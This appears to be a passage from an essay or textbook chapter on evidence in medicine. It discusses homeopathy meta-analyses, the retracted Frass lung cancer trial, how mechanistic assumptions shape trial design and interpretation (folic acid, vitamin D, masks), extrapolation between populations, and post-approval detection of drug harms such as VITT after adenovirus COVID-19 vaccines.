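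Hamre and colleagues accuse Shang's team of arguing in a circle. They say Shang's team assumed that homeopathy doesn't work, saw that small trials gave better results than large ones, attributed the difference to bias because of that assumption, and then presented the result as evidence that homeopathy doesn't work. Hamre and colleagues rightly point out that small trials can show larger effects for reasons other than bias, such as sicker patients or more careful treatment.

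The charge of circularity is unfair to the overall argument. The case against 30C remedies rests on counting molecules and measuring water, which scientists did without looking at any homeopathy trial, so reviewers can use that knowledge to judge a trial without circularity. Their reasoning would be circular if they rejected a positive trial because homeopathy is implausible and then counted the rejection as fresh evidence of implausibility. Shang's team also applied the same analysis to conventional drugs, which did show an effect. The charge is stronger against the choice of cut-off, because a reviewer who is already sure of the answer may stop looking once the analysis gives it.

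Scientists have also been wrong about what is impossible. In the 19th century, the physicist Lord Kelvin used the rate at which the earth loses heat to calculate that it was too young for evolution to have happened as Darwin described. His mathematics was sound, but he didn't know how heat moves deep inside the earth or that radioactive elements produce more heat. In medicine, many doctors long believed that bacteria couldn't live in stomach acid, so they missed the cause of most stomach ulcers.

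Cases like these are a good reason not to set the probability at zero, and perhaps to prefer one in a thousand to one in a million, but not much more. People remember the famous mistakes and forget the many perpetual-motion machines that skeptics were right to dismiss. Any competent laboratory could reproduce the evidence that eventually overturned Kelvin's estimate. Homeopaths have looked for such evidence without much success. Cukaci and colleagues describe a well-known claim that antibodies still activate white blood cells after extreme dilution. Visitors to the laboratory found statistical flaws in the work, and an independent team couldn't reproduce the result. Another researcher reported that extremely dilute salts change how frozen, irradiated water glows when it warms up. A later study found no significant difference, but other papers had cited the original 169 times and the failed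 repetition only 21 times. Hamre and colleagues say that other laboratory effects are "partially replicable", which is too weak to justify revising chemistry.

The charge of a double standard is harder to answer. Hamre and colleagues report that about 60% of the trials in Mathie's two reviews had a high risk of bias, compared with 61% in a large sample of trials from mainstream reviews. In Shang's data, 21 of the 110 homeopathy trials met the standard for higher quality, but only 9 of the 110 conventional ones did. Ullman also relays a complaint that Shang's team noted a substantial benefit in eight trials on acute respiratory infections, said that eight were too few to rely on, and then based their main conclusion on a different set of eight.

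Asking for more evidence from homeopathy is not in itself unfair. A bank asks for more proof from a customer withdrawing a million dollars than from one withdrawing twenty, and the Bayesian calculation uses the same factor of 16 in every case. But the implausibility argument also gives critics a reason to trust small trials less in general, a conclusion they rarely draw. If homeopathic remedies do nothing, then the pooled odds ratio of 2.45 in Linde's review measures how far the results of ordinary-looking trials can exceed the true effect. Doctors should therefore also be wary of a conventional drug supported by similar trials, with a similar odds ratio and only a loose story about how it works.

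### A lung cancer trial and its retraction

In 2020 *The Oncologist*, a respected cancer journal, published a trial by Michael Frass and 15 co-authors. They gave people with advanced lung cancer individually chosen remedies or placebos, in addition to conventional treatment, and described the trial as randomized and double-blind. Few cancer drugs achieve the benefit the trial reported. According to ECSO's *Celebrated homeopathy study based on data manipulation and falsification*, patients on homeopathy lived about 70% longer than those on placebo and reported a better quality of life.

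Ernst (2026), in *Trials and tribulations of responsible people trying to uphold scientific standards*, reproduces the abstract of a paper he wrote with other critics, who say that questions about the trial arose quickly because homeopathy contradicts established science. The critics then looked for faults in the trial itself. Norbert Aust, a retired engineer, and Viktor Weisshäupl, a retired anesthesiologist, compared the published paper with the plans that Frass's team had filed in a public registry. Retraction Watch's *Homeopathy for cancer paper extensively corrected after watchdog agency requested retraction* reports that they found changes in the number of patients, the types of cancer, the length of follow-up and the reasons for excluding people. They also found that the protocol, dated January 2011 but uploaded in July 2019, mentioned a version of a statistics program that did not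 exist in 2011. In *A thorough analysis of Prof M Frass recent homeopathy trial*, Aust and Weisshäupl (2021) judged that someone had probably removed patients with bad outcomes after seeing the results.

The Medical University of Vienna asked Austria's research integrity agency to investigate. The Skeptic's *Research into homeopathy* reports that the agency let the principal investigator reply in writing and that he submitted a large amount of material. In 2022 the agency asked the journal to retract the paper, based on findings that do not depend on whether homeopathy can work. According to Retraction Watch, the agency concluded that the trial had not been double-blind and placebo-controlled as described, that the authors had substantially changed the plan, including the main outcome, while the trial was running, and that they had excluded many patients afterward. It called the survival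 data "fully implausible" and compatible with someone having selectively deleted records. Patients with advanced lung cancer had also reported a much higher quality of life than the general population.

Frass rejected the agency's allegations. The journal published a warning to readers in October 2022 and, in September 2024, a long correction stating that the missing details did not affect the results. Frass said this proved that the paper was correct and the allegations "completely unfounded". In an accompanying editorial, the editors suggested that laboratories look for anticancer compounds in the remedies. Aust replied that the suggestion was irrelevant if the data were not valid.

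In a joint statement to Retraction Watch, Aust, Weisshäupl and Sitte (2025) say that the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, then directed the journal to talk to the agency and the university. They say the three organizations met by video in June 2025.

That October the journal drafted a notice, The Oncologist's *Retraction of* (2025), which gave two reasons for retracting the paper. The authors had not reported how they changed doses and dilutions for individual patients, which made the trial hard to repeat, and they had not disclosed that Frass's clinic was marketing and prescribing the same remedies during the trial. In *Author's response to the Decision to Retract*, Frass (2025) replied that any trained homeopath could repeat the procedure and that 75% of the patients had stayed on the same main remedy throughout. He also denied marketing anything, and said that prescribing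 medicines nobody can patent is no more a conflict of interest than prescribing antibiotics. The first answer is weak, because anyone checking the result, including a trained homeopath, needs to know what each patient took. The second has some merit, since many doctors test treatments that they also prescribe.

The journal dropped both reasons from the retraction notice it published on November 24, 2025. *Finally the long awaited retraction notice of the infamous study by Frass* (Ernst, 2025) reproduces the text. The journal cited "continued uncertainty" and the issues covered in its earlier corrections, and said it no longer had confidence in the results and conclusions. It mentioned the agency's request but did not adopt or reject the agency's findings, and it did not say homeopathy is implausible. Nine of the 16 authors disagreed with the retraction, one agreed and six did not comment.

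Because the journal said so little, each side can give its own account of the retraction. Critics attribute it to proven misconduct, which the journal never stated. A commenter defending the trial on Ernst's blog said the paper was retracted mainly because some people think homeopathy is impossible, and noted that aspirin, lithium and general anesthesia worked before anyone could explain them. The journal didn't give that reason either, and the agency's findings would be just as damaging to a trial of chemotherapy.

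Implausibility was a good reason to compare the paper with its protocol, because a 70% gain in survival from a remedy with no known way of working is more likely to come from error or misconduct than from the remedy. But if critics check only the results they find incredible, similar faults in trials of plausible drugs will mostly stay in the literature, and doctors will go on prescribing those drugs. Aust and Weisshäupl found the changed plans by reading a public registry, and anyone could do the same for a trial whose result nobody doubts.

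## What a trial result means without a mechanism: design, measurement and other patients

Before a trial starts, researchers have to choose the dose, when patients take it, what to measure and when to measure it. They base these choices mostly on what they believe about mechanisms. A public registry lets anyone check whether the researchers kept to their plan, but it doesn't show whether the plan could have answered their question. So even a doctor who cares only about difference-making evidence may need some physiology to tell what a trial has tested.

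### Folic acid and the first four weeks

The neural tube is the part of an embryo that becomes the brain and spinal cord. It closes by about 28 days after conception, and if it doesn't close fully, the baby has a defect such as spina bifida. Britain's Medical Research Council ran a trial to test whether folic acid, a B vitamin, prevents these defects. It recruited women who had already had an affected pregnancy and planned another. They took capsules, with or without folic acid, from before conception until the 12th week of pregnancy. In 1991 the researchers reported 6 affected pregnancies among 593 women who took folic acid and 21 among 602 who didn't.

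Greenhalgh (2026), in *Adding a ‘+’ to ‘EBM’ Is Insufficient and Misleading*, imagines the same trial, except that women start the supplements at their first antenatal visit. Many women don't yet know they are pregnant on day 28. By that visit, the tube would already have closed or failed to close, so the trial would have found no benefit. A larger trial would only have made researchers more confident in the null result.

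That result would be correct about starting folic acid at the first visit, which doesn't prevent these defects. But a reviewer who knew no embryology could easily conclude, wrongly, that folic acid doesn't prevent them at all. Researchers can't test for a correlation until they decide whether the supposed cause is taking folic acid while pregnant or taking it before day 28.

Without knowing any embryology, researchers could discover that timing matters by randomly assigning women to different starting dates. But they would also have to test the dose, the form of the vitamin, the time of day and everything else that might matter. Knowing the mechanism helps them choose the few differences worth testing in a trial.

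Greenhalgh gives other examples. Steroids help the lungs of babies who are about to be born early, but they take about 24 hours to work and wear off after about a week. If reviewers count every mother who received the drug, including those who gave birth an hour or a month later, the benefit looks smaller than it is, and a standard check for bias won't detect this. In trials of ways to quit smoking, researchers often check that people have stopped by testing for cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine. Someone who has quit using nicotine patches will fail that test, so trials of patches have to measure carbon monoxide in the breath instead.

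Mechanisms matter more for interpreting null results than positive ones. If a sound trial finds fewer affected babies among women on folic acid, the capsules made the difference, even if embryologists are wrong about the neural tube. A null result could mean that the treatment doesn't work or that the trial missed the effect. With the error rates assumed earlier for the prayer and homeopathy trials, one null trial lowers the probability that a treatment works from 50% to 17%. But if the trial gave the treatment too late to work, the null result should leave the probability at 50%. A reviewer who thinks there is an even chance that the trial gave the treatment too late should put the probability at about 38%.

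### What counts as low vitamin D

Folic acid is an easy case because everyone now agrees about the neural tube. Phyllis Illari and Federica Russo chose a less settled one in *Practical Tools for Using Evidence of Mechanisms to Establish Correlations* (2026), which Greenhalgh's paper discusses. A doctor who wants to know whether a patient lacks vitamin D sends blood to a laboratory and gets back a number. Illari and Russo show that this number depends on four decisions:

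- **Which form of the vitamin to measure.** The active form seems the obvious choice, but it is unstable, and its level can rise as vitamin D runs short. Laboratories therefore measure 25(OH)D, the form from which the body makes it.
- **What level counts as a deficiency.** Experts still disagree. Some put the line at 12 nanograms per milliliter and others at 20.
- **Whether to count all of it.** Much of the vitamin D in blood is attached to a protein, and people have different amounts of that protein.
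- **Which laboratory method to use.** The differences between methods hardly mattered when doctors were thinking only about bones. They may matter in research on cancer, infection and heart disease.

The same decisions affect how one reads the trials. Several large trials of vitamin D supplements have found no general benefit, and Greenhalgh reports that Roger Bouillon and colleagues suggest this may be because most participants already had enough vitamin D. That explanation would be good if vitamin D helps only people below some threshold, but poor if more of it always helps a little.

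People can use an explanation like this to excuse many failed trials. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 50% chance that the supplement works, and then five trials find no effect. If each trial had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, that probability should fall to less than 0.1%. But if the reviewer thinks there is a 50% chance that all five recruited the wrong people, it should fall only to about 33%, and more trials of the same kind would hardly lower it.

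But researchers can test this explanation. In VITAL, an American trial of nearly 26,000 older adults, about one in eight of those with blood measurements had low levels at the start, below 20 nanograms per milliliter. They had no clear benefit against cancer or heart disease either, though there were too few of them to rule one out. A trial that recruited only people with a deficiency would be a much better test.

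*From Routine Supplementation to Targeted Repletion* therefore separates routine supplements for unselected people from treatment of a documented deficiency, and treats the supposed benefits beyond bone and muscle as mostly unproven. Grant and Wimalawansa (2026) go much further in *Vitamin D and Health*, arguing that drug-style trials are often inappropriate for nutrients, which work differently from drugs, and that well-designed observational studies establish causation instead. That would let supporters of vitamin D dismiss almost any null trial. Observational studies also supported hormone replacement therapy until a large trial contradicted them.

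### Masks, respirators and the Cochrane review

The argument over face masks involves similar questions. In 2023 Cochrane, a publisher of systematic reviews named after Archie Cochrane, released the review of mask trials that Trofimov and Williamson found inconclusive. The trials showed no clear benefit from surgical masks, and no clear difference between surgical masks and N95 respirators, which fit closely and filter finer particles. *Protocol* recounts that the press, much of the public and one of the review's own authors took this to mean that masks don't work, and that Cochrane's editor-in-chief had to issue a clarification.

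*Mechanisms Matter* (Ratnayake 2026) looks at the review's five trials comparing masks with respirators. A sick person breathes out large droplets, which soon fall to the ground, and smaller particles called aerosols, which can hang in the air and fill a room. A nurse needs protection only when she is close to a sick patient if the virus travels mainly in droplets, but she may need it for her whole shift if it travels in aerosols.

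| Trial | When people wore the masks or respirators | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ontario nurses, 2009 | Within 1 meter of a feverish patient, and during high-risk procedures | No clear difference |
| Sydney households, 2009 | In the same room as a sick child | No clear difference; by day 5, less than a third were complying |
| Beijing hospitals, 2011 | All shift | Respiratory illness in 6.7% with masks, and in 4.6% and 3.3% of two respirator groups |
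| Beijing hospitals, 2013 | All shift, except for one group that wore respirators only for high-risk procedures | Respiratory illness in 17.1% with masks, 11.8% with respirators for procedures only and 7.2% with respirators all shift |
| American clinics, 2019 | Within 1.83 meters of a patient who might be infectious | Influenza in 7.2% with masks and 8.2% with respirators |

The Ontario and American researchers described droplets as the main route of transmission, had staff wear protection only near patients, and found no difference. The Beijing researchers did not commit to a main route, had staff wear respirators for the whole shift, and found some differences. Ratnayake concludes that the results depended partly on when staff wore the respirators.

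This comparison between trials is weak evidence because the trials also differed in wards, viruses and outcomes. The clearest differences in Beijing were in symptoms and bacteria. Staff knew what they were wearing, which could have affected the symptoms they reported. Laboratory tests in the 2013 trial found viruses in 3.3%, 3.3% and 2.2% of staff in the three groups, which is not a convincing difference.

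The 2013 trial contains a fairer test, because the researchers randomized hospital staff to wear respirators either all shift or only for procedures. Of those assigned to wear them all shift, 7.2% became ill, compared with 11.8% of those assigned to wear them only for procedures. So the best evidence that timing matters is difference-making evidence, though researchers probably wouldn't have made this comparison without first thinking about how viruses travel. The Cochrane reviewers merged the two groups, which hides the difference. Ratnayake thinks it plausible that keeping them separate would have changed the review's conclusion about respirators, but she doesn't redo the calculation.

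She is more convincing about how the reviewers rated the trials. They gave the American trial the best possible rating in all six categories of bias. These categories cover things like randomization, blinding and missing data, so a trial can do well in all of them even if people took their respirators off while they were still exposed. The reviewers also rated the 2013 trial at low risk of bias from lack of blinding because it confirmed infections with laboratory tests, but they rated several other trials that did the same at high risk. Laboratory tests don't fully remove this bias, because wearing a respirator all day might make a nurse more cautious outside work, so that she actually catches fewer infections.

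Ratnayake's other case concerns when to measure. A British trial gave 129 people with long-lasting depression usual care, either alone or with 18 months of psychoanalytic therapy. On a scale where higher scores are worse, the groups averaged 16.4 with therapy and 17.9 without it at the end of treatment, a difference that could have been due to chance. Two years later they averaged 15.9 and 20.1, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers had expected benefits to emerge late because, in their theory, patients gradually learn to think differently about painful experiences. But patients who had the therapy hardly changed after it ended, and the gap widened mostly because the others got worse. The long follow-up was worthwhile even if the theory behind it is wrong.

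### A review that explains its null results

Greenhalgh's team has since reviewed mask studies by asking what each could have detected. *Supplementary Material for Greenhalgh et al ‘The mask efficacy controversy reconsidered …’* lists 37 included studies and 29 rejected ones. The team counts 21 of the 37 as credible evidence about whether masks work and lists the other 16 separately, often commenting that a null result was "mechanistically expected".

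Some of these verdicts are hard to dispute. In a trial of nearly 40,000 people in Guinea-Bissau, only 3.1% wore the masks they received, so nobody should have expected a difference. An orthodox reviewer would agree, because that verdict depends on how many people wore masks rather than on a theory of transmission. The verdict on a trial in Bangkok households depends more on mechanism. Family members slept near the sick person, and nobody wore a mask in bed.

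Other conclusions are more doubtful. The team counts three household trials as evidence for masks, although they found no overall effect, because people who started early or wore their masks consistently caught fewer infections. But people who follow instructions also differ from those who don't in other ways that can affect their health. In the Coronary Drug Project, a large American heart trial, 15% of the men who reliably took their placebo died within five years, compared with 28% of those who didn't.

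The team also put below its cutoff three studies in which masked people had fewer infections, from China, an American aircraft carrier and a university in Missouri, so it didn't simply keep whatever favored masks. It gives high weight to only one study, a randomized trial of about 342,000 adults in Bangladesh. Promotion there raised mask use from 13% to 42%, and confirmed symptomatic infections fell by about 9% (with an interval from 18% to 0%). Still, someone who knows that a trial found no effect can usually think of a mechanism that the trial missed. The verdicts would be more persuasive if reviewers had judged each design before seeing its result.

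That matters because reviewers of masks disagree so much. *Synthesis challenges in complex evidence* (Greenhalgh, Ratnayake and colleagues, 2026) examined 66 systematic reviews and found widely varying conclusions, along with unreliable ratings of bias where reviewers didn't know the subject or the methods well. An earlier review, *Masks and respirators for prevention of respiratory infections* (Greenhalgh, MacIntyre and colleagues), drew on many kinds of evidence and concluded that masks work. Raina MacIntyre, who co-wrote it, had led three of the five trials in the table above. Hilda Bastian discussed that review in *What a New Review Reveals About the Mask Effectiveness Debate* (PLOS Blogs) and wrote that the evidence was still not strong enough to end the argument.

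### Whether reviewers can appraise the two separately

Reviewers who follow the EBM+ handbook appraise the trials and the mechanistic studies separately, then combine the results. Greenhalgh, who works with Williamson on a project to develop such methods, now thinks this is a mistake. She argues that trials have mechanistic assumptions built into them, so a reviewer who looks at the correlation first has already missed part of what needs checking. She says the correction EBM needs is "not additive but constitutive", meaning that reviewers should examine the mechanistic assumptions behind every trial's variables, timing and likely biases as part of judging the trial.

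A defender of EBM+ can correctly reply that the theory separates two claims, not two sets of studies. But separating the claims requires already knowing which correlation is in question, and in the folic acid case reviewers need embryology to know that. This seems to be a reason to repair the procedure rather than abandon it, since reviewers could use their knowledge of mechanisms to define the variables and then appraise the evidence much as before.

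Supporters of orthodox EBM can say that they already do this, and M. Hassan Murad and Samer Saadi argued in 2022 that EBM had adapted. Ratnayake herself notes that Cochrane's handbook advises reviewers to consider how complex treatments might work, and that a standard checklist for trial protocols includes a section on it. GRADE assessors can also mark down a late-starting folic acid trial for indirectness. On this view, researchers use physiology to frame the question and the trial to answer it. That division of labor is sensible and, for positive results, mostly right. But the Cochrane mask reviewers had this advice and still merged two groups who wore respirators at different times, so the advice may be too weak in practice.

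Greenhalgh also concedes that her own side has a serious gap, because researchers have elaborate tools for judging trials but "nothing comparable exists for mechanism". Illari and Russo's tables record whether a study relies on a mechanism and whether the literature it cites supports that mechanism, but they don't help a reviewer choose between two mechanisms that look equally plausible. Without a way to choose, she warns, reviewers may give the authority of a method to "whichever account is nearest to hand".

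Taken literally, her claim that nothing exists is too strong. The handbook by Parkkinen and colleagues has steps for grading mechanistic studies, and *Can Evidential Pluralism mitigate bias and motivated reasoning?* lists tools for assessing bias in test-tube experiments, qualitative studies and much else. These would help a reviewer judge whether a laboratory study measured aerosols properly, but not how much of the influenza on a hospital ward travels by aerosol, which the designers of the mask trials needed to know. A narrower version of her complaint therefore holds, because reviewers have no accepted tool for deciding which of two rival mechanisms to believe.

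### From one group of patients to another

Even if the researchers chose the right variables, timing and measurements, and the trial found a real benefit, a doctor whose patients weren't in the trial still has to extrapolate, that is, infer that an effect found in one population will hold in another. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright says a trial can show that a treatment works *somewhere*, but the doctor needs to know whether it will work for their own patients. Randomization doesn't help with this, because it makes the two groups within a trial similar to each other, not to patients outside it.

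Cartwright's best-known example is a pair of nutrition programs. One, in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, taught mothers about nutrition and provided extra food, and it appeared to reduce malnutrition among young children. A similar program in Bangladesh had little success. One explanation is that in many Bangladeshi households the men did the shopping and the mother-in-law decided who ate what, so mothers could not act on the advice, even though it was as true there as in Tamil Nadu.

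An average effect can also change even if the treatment stays the same. Tamoxifen, a breast cancer drug, acts on the estrogen receptor, which some tumors have and others largely lack. Suppose, using invented figures, that 40% of patients relapse without the drug, whatever their tumor. With the drug, 25% of patients with receptor-rich tumors relapse, while the rate for those with receptor-poor tumors stays at 40%. One hospital runs a trial, and another wants to use the result.

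| | Hospital that ran the trial | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with receptor-rich tumors | 80% | 30% |
| Relapses without the drug | 40% | 40% |
| Relapses with the drug | 28% | 35.5% |
| Average benefit | 12 percentage points | 4.5 percentage points |
| Patients treated to prevent one relapse | about 8 | about 22 |

The trial has no bias, yet its result is wrong by a factor of nearly three for the second hospital. It also describes no individual group, since the benefit is 15 points for some patients and zero for others. The second hospital can correct the figure by weighting the effect in each group by that group's share of its own patients:

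0.3 × 15 + 0.7 × 0 = 4.5.

The correction works only if the drug affects each kind of tumor the same way in both hospitals, and if the doctors have sorted patients by the characteristic that changes the drug's effect. If they had sorted them by age, the correction could have been useless. A hospital that adopts an AI tool tested elsewhere faces the same problem.

Researchers could look through the trial data for groups that respond differently, but if they check enough groups, some will differ by chance. In 1988 a trial of more than 17,000 patients showed that aspirin saves lives after a heart attack. To show how such searches can mislead, the trial report also divided patients by star sign, and aspirin seemed slightly harmful for those born under Gemini or Libra. Doctors ignore that result but act on the one for receptor-poor tumors, partly because they know of a way the receptor could matter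 but no way a star sign could.

Marchionni and Reijula argue in *What is mechanistic evidence, and why do we need it for policy?* that extrapolation requires evidence about the factors that carry or alter an effect, and that any research method can supply it. Tamoxifen is a good example. Biology suggested dividing patients by receptor status, and a large 2011 analysis of randomized trials compared the drug's benefits in the two groups.

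### The extrapolator's circle

The philosopher Daniel Steel proposed a more systematic way to extrapolate in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). Researchers first work out the mechanism in the population they studied, such as laboratory rats. They then compare it with the mechanism in the population they care about, at the steps where the two are most likely to differ. One of Steel's examples is aflatoxin, a poison made by mold on peanuts and grain. Small amounts give rats liver cancer, but mice are highly resistant because their livers quickly neutralize the form that damages DNA. Human livers do this much less effectively, so the rat is the better guide for humans.

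The obvious difficulty in extrapolating a result is what Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. Researchers study rats because they can't do the same experiment on people. But to know that rats are a good guide, they have to know how the mechanism works in people, and if they knew that, they might not need the rat study. A doctor deciding whether a trial in 50-year-olds applies to an 85-year-old patient has the same problem.

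Steel replies that researchers can judge whether a comparison is good without knowing everything about the target. They can skip steps they have good reason to think are alike and concentrate on late steps, because an early difference that affects the outcome has to show up in later steps too. If a poison damages DNA equally in human and rat liver cells, it matters less whether the earlier steps differed. It also takes less knowledge to conclude that something causes cancer in people than to say how many cases it will cause.

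Howick, Glasziou and Aronson accept that mechanisms can help with extrapolation but doubt that they can solve the problem. Besides the extrapolator's circle and Howick's usual worries about incomplete knowledge and paradoxical effects, they point out that a mechanism studied under tight laboratory control may not work the same way elsewhere. Incomplete knowledge is a particular problem for Steel's shortcut, because comparing late steps is safe only if the treatment has no other important route to the outcome. Encainide and flecainide suppressed extra heartbeats, a late step on the expected route to fewer deaths, but killed patients by a different route.

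So Steel escapes the circle only where the step to compare is easier to study than the outcome, and where researchers have reason to think they know the important routes. Lithium meets the first condition. The kidneys, which clear it from the body, usually work more slowly in old age, so a psychiatrist can expect an 85-year-old to need a smaller dose than the patients in most trials. She can check this with a blood test within days. To learn whether the same blood level prevents as many episodes at 85 as at 50, she would need to follow older patients on the drug.

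## Finding rare drug harms after approval

After a drug goes on sale, many more people take it than took part in its trials, including people who are very old, very sick or on several other medicines. Some of its harms are discovered only then. Researchers must detect them without random assignment and often without knowing how the drug could cause them, since most research on a new drug examines how it helps. *Causal Pluralism in Medicine and its Implications for Clinical Practice* notes that even trials of side effects usually start with little or no evidence of mechanism.

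### What trials are too small to see

In *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval* (2026), Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues counted how many people had taken each of the 498 new medicines that the European Union approved between 2011 and 2023. The yearly median fell from about 1,900 people in 2011 to generally below 900 from 2017 on.

If none of n people has a given reaction, the true risk could still be as high as about 3/n. This "rule of three" comes from asking which risk p would leave only a 5% chance of seeing no cases:

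(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Applied to the medians that Bouwman and colleagues report, it gives:

| Type of medicine | Median number of people studied | Risk that could remain if nobody had the reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | 9,772 | 1 in 3,300 |
| Medicines other than those for rare diseases | 1,787 | 1 in 600 |
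| Medicines for rare diseases | 333 | 1 in 110 |

When a company reports seeing no serious harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how many patients it studied, for how long, and how hard it looked. For drugs taken for years, an international guideline calls for following only 100 people for a full year. A harm that takes a year to appear could affect 3% of patients and still not show up in a group that small.

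Researchers would need about 300,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a reaction that affects 1 person in 100,000. They may not learn much from one case if the illness also occurs without the drug. If a drug doubles the risk of a heart attack from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, a trial would need about 23,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

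### What regulators learn from reports

Pharmacovigilance is the work of finding and assessing drug harms, mostly after approval. Much of it starts with spontaneous reports, in which a doctor, patient or company tells a regulator about an illness that began after someone took a drug. These reports don't show how common a reaction is, because they miss an unknown number of cases and don't record how many people took the drug without harm.

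Analysts get around the missing number of users by comparing reports with other reports. In this invented example, they look at liver failure:

| | Liver failure | All other events | Total reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 2,000 | 498,000 | 500,000 |

Liver failure makes up 2% of the reports on the new drug and 0.4% of the reports on other drugs, so the proportional reporting ratio is 5. This kind of comparison is called disproportionality analysis. By a common rule of thumb, analysts look further if the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three cases, and chance is an unlikely explanation.

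The ratio depends partly on how many reports the drug receives for other problems, so a ratio of 5 doesn't mean that the drug makes liver failure five times as likely. If a television program about headaches led to another 1,000 reports of headache on the new drug, the ratio would fall to 2.5 even though the risk of liver failure hadn't changed. Doctors may also give a drug mainly to people who were already at risk. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) gives the example of insulin. Doctors often prescribe it late in diabetes, when heart attacks are already more common, so insulin can wrongly appear to cause them.

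Assessors also judge individual reports. *Revised World Health Organization (WHO)'s causality assessment of adverse events following immunization* describes the WHO scale, on which a reaction is "probable" if the timing fits and nothing else explains it, and "possible" if the timing fits but another disease or drug could also explain it. The Naranjo questionnaire, another common tool, scores the answers to ten questions, such as whether the patient got better after stopping the drug and whether the reaction came back when she took it again.

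The answer to that last question can be very informative, as it was for Cade's first lithium patient, but doctors rarely want to repeat a dangerous reaction. *Magnitude, Preventability, and Determinants of Adverse Drug Reactions Among Hospitalized Obstetric Patients* applied the questionnaire to 52 suspected reactions in an Ethiopian hospital. In about 80% of cases, nobody knew what would happen if the patient took the drug again. The researchers rated 33 reactions as possible and 18 as doubtful.

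These judgments depend partly on knowledge of mechanisms. Assessors need some physiology to say whether three days is a plausible delay before a rash or a tumor appears, and analysts with hundreds of high ratios tend to start with those that make pharmacological sense. But the lack of a known mechanism is a poor reason to dismiss a report. Aronson, La Caze and colleagues write in *The use of mechanistic evidence in drug approval* (2018) that most adverse effects come from a drug acting on something other than its intended target, so knowing how a drug treats a disease may reveal little about the harm it causes.

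### When one report is enough

Evidence hierarchies put single case reports near the bottom. Aronson and Hauben (2006), in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, argue that a few such reports are convincing enough to need no confirmation. They describe four situations:

| What the report shows | Example | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The drug is what the injury is made of | A kidney stone consisting mostly of triamterene, a drug that increases urine | A trace of the drug may have settled on an older stone |
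| The injury has a location or pattern specific to the drug | Mouth ulcers where someone has applied aspirin | With injections, the culprit may be latex in the container |
| A test on the patient reproduces the damage | A rash that appears where both the drug and ultraviolet light reach the skin | The drug and the light may each irritate the skin slightly |
| The patient has an infection that came from the product | The microbe in the patient matches the one in a contaminated batch | The match may be too loose |

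Aronson and Hauben compare a kidney stone made of the drug triamterene to catching a suspect red-handed. The stone is good mechanistic and difference-making evidence. Chemical analysis shows how the drug did the damage, and the stone could not have formed in someone who never took the drug. The rate of such stones without the drug is therefore known to be zero, so no comparison group is needed.

Such a report doesn't show whether the reaction affects one patient in fifty or one in a million, and Aronson and Hauben say finding out takes further studies. Their argument also doesn't cover most of the harms regulators worry about, such as a heart attack caused by a painkiller, which looks like any other heart attack.

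### Blood clots after COVID-19 vaccines

The vaccines from AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson used an adenovirus, a type of virus that often causes colds, to carry a coronavirus gene into cells. In mid-February 2021, a healthy 49-year-old health worker received the AstraZeneca vaccine. *SARS-CoV-2 Vaccination and the Bridge between First and Fourth Dose* reports that she had chills, fever and nausea from day 5. In the hospital, doctors found a clot in an abdominal vein. She died on day 11, and the autopsy showed another clot in the veins of her brain.

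Norway stopped using the vaccine on March 11, after giving 132,488 first doses, mostly to health workers under 65. Within two weeks, according to *Vaccine Induced Immune Thrombotic Thrombocytopenia*, doctors there saw five vaccinated people with clots in the brain's veins and one with a clot in an abdominal vein. All six had low platelet counts. Clots in the brain's veins ordinarily affect about 1.5 people in 100,000 a year, so fewer than 0.2 cases would be expected in a group this size in a month, even including people with normal platelet counts. Doctors counted these cases because they had already noticed them, which makes any cluster look more surprising than it is, but chance was still a very poor explanation.

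The low platelets were a clue to the mechanism. People with too few platelets usually bleed, but in a rare reaction to heparin, a blood thinner, they also form clots. Their antibodies attach to platelet factor 4 (PF4), a protein that platelets release, and the resulting clumps activate more platelets. Greinacher, Thiele and colleagues (2021), in *Thrombotic Thrombocytopenia after ChAdOx1 nCov-19 Vaccination*, looked for the same antibodies in 11 patients from Germany and Austria, none of whom had taken heparin before falling ill. NEJM Journal Watch reports that every available sample contained the antibodies and activated platelets in the laboratory. In the first Norwegian report, *Thrombosis and Thrombocytopenia after ChAdOx1 nCoV-19 Vaccination* (2021), all five patients had high levels of antibodies to PF4, and three died.

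The antibodies alone do not cause clots. *High Prevalence of Anti-PF4 Antibodies Following ChAdOx1 nCov-19 (AZD1222) Vaccination* describes 43 vaccinated people without clots, 29 of whom had low levels of antibodies to PF4 that didn't activate platelets. A doctor relying on the antibody test alone might therefore have diagnosed the syndrome in people who were well. By adding the activation test, doctors could recognize a distinct disease, now called VITT (vaccine-induced immune thrombocytopenia and thrombosis). They could also treat it with immune globulin, pooled antibodies from blood donors, which stopped the platelet activation in the test tube.

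### How regulators weighed the clots

On March 18, a week after Norway's decision, the European Medicines Agency said that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks but warned doctors and patients about the clots. By April 7 it had reports of 169 clots in the brain's veins and 53 in abdominal veins among about 34 million vaccinated people, according to *An Insight into the Role of Postmortem Immunohistochemistry*. That is about 1 in 150,000, compared with 1 in 22,000 in Norway. The Norwegian figure was based on only six cases, so the true rate there could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 60,000. The European rate was probably too low, because doctors don't report every case and some of the 34 million had only just been vaccinated. Norway had also vaccinated mostly younger adults, who turned out to be at higher risk.

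Britain began offering people under 30 a different vaccine on the same day, and later extended this to people under 40. Denmark dropped the AstraZeneca vaccine. The United States didn't use it, but regulators there paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine for ten days after six similar cases in about 6.8 million doses. That vaccine used a different adenovirus, so these cases made it more likely that the cause was something adenoviruses have in common.

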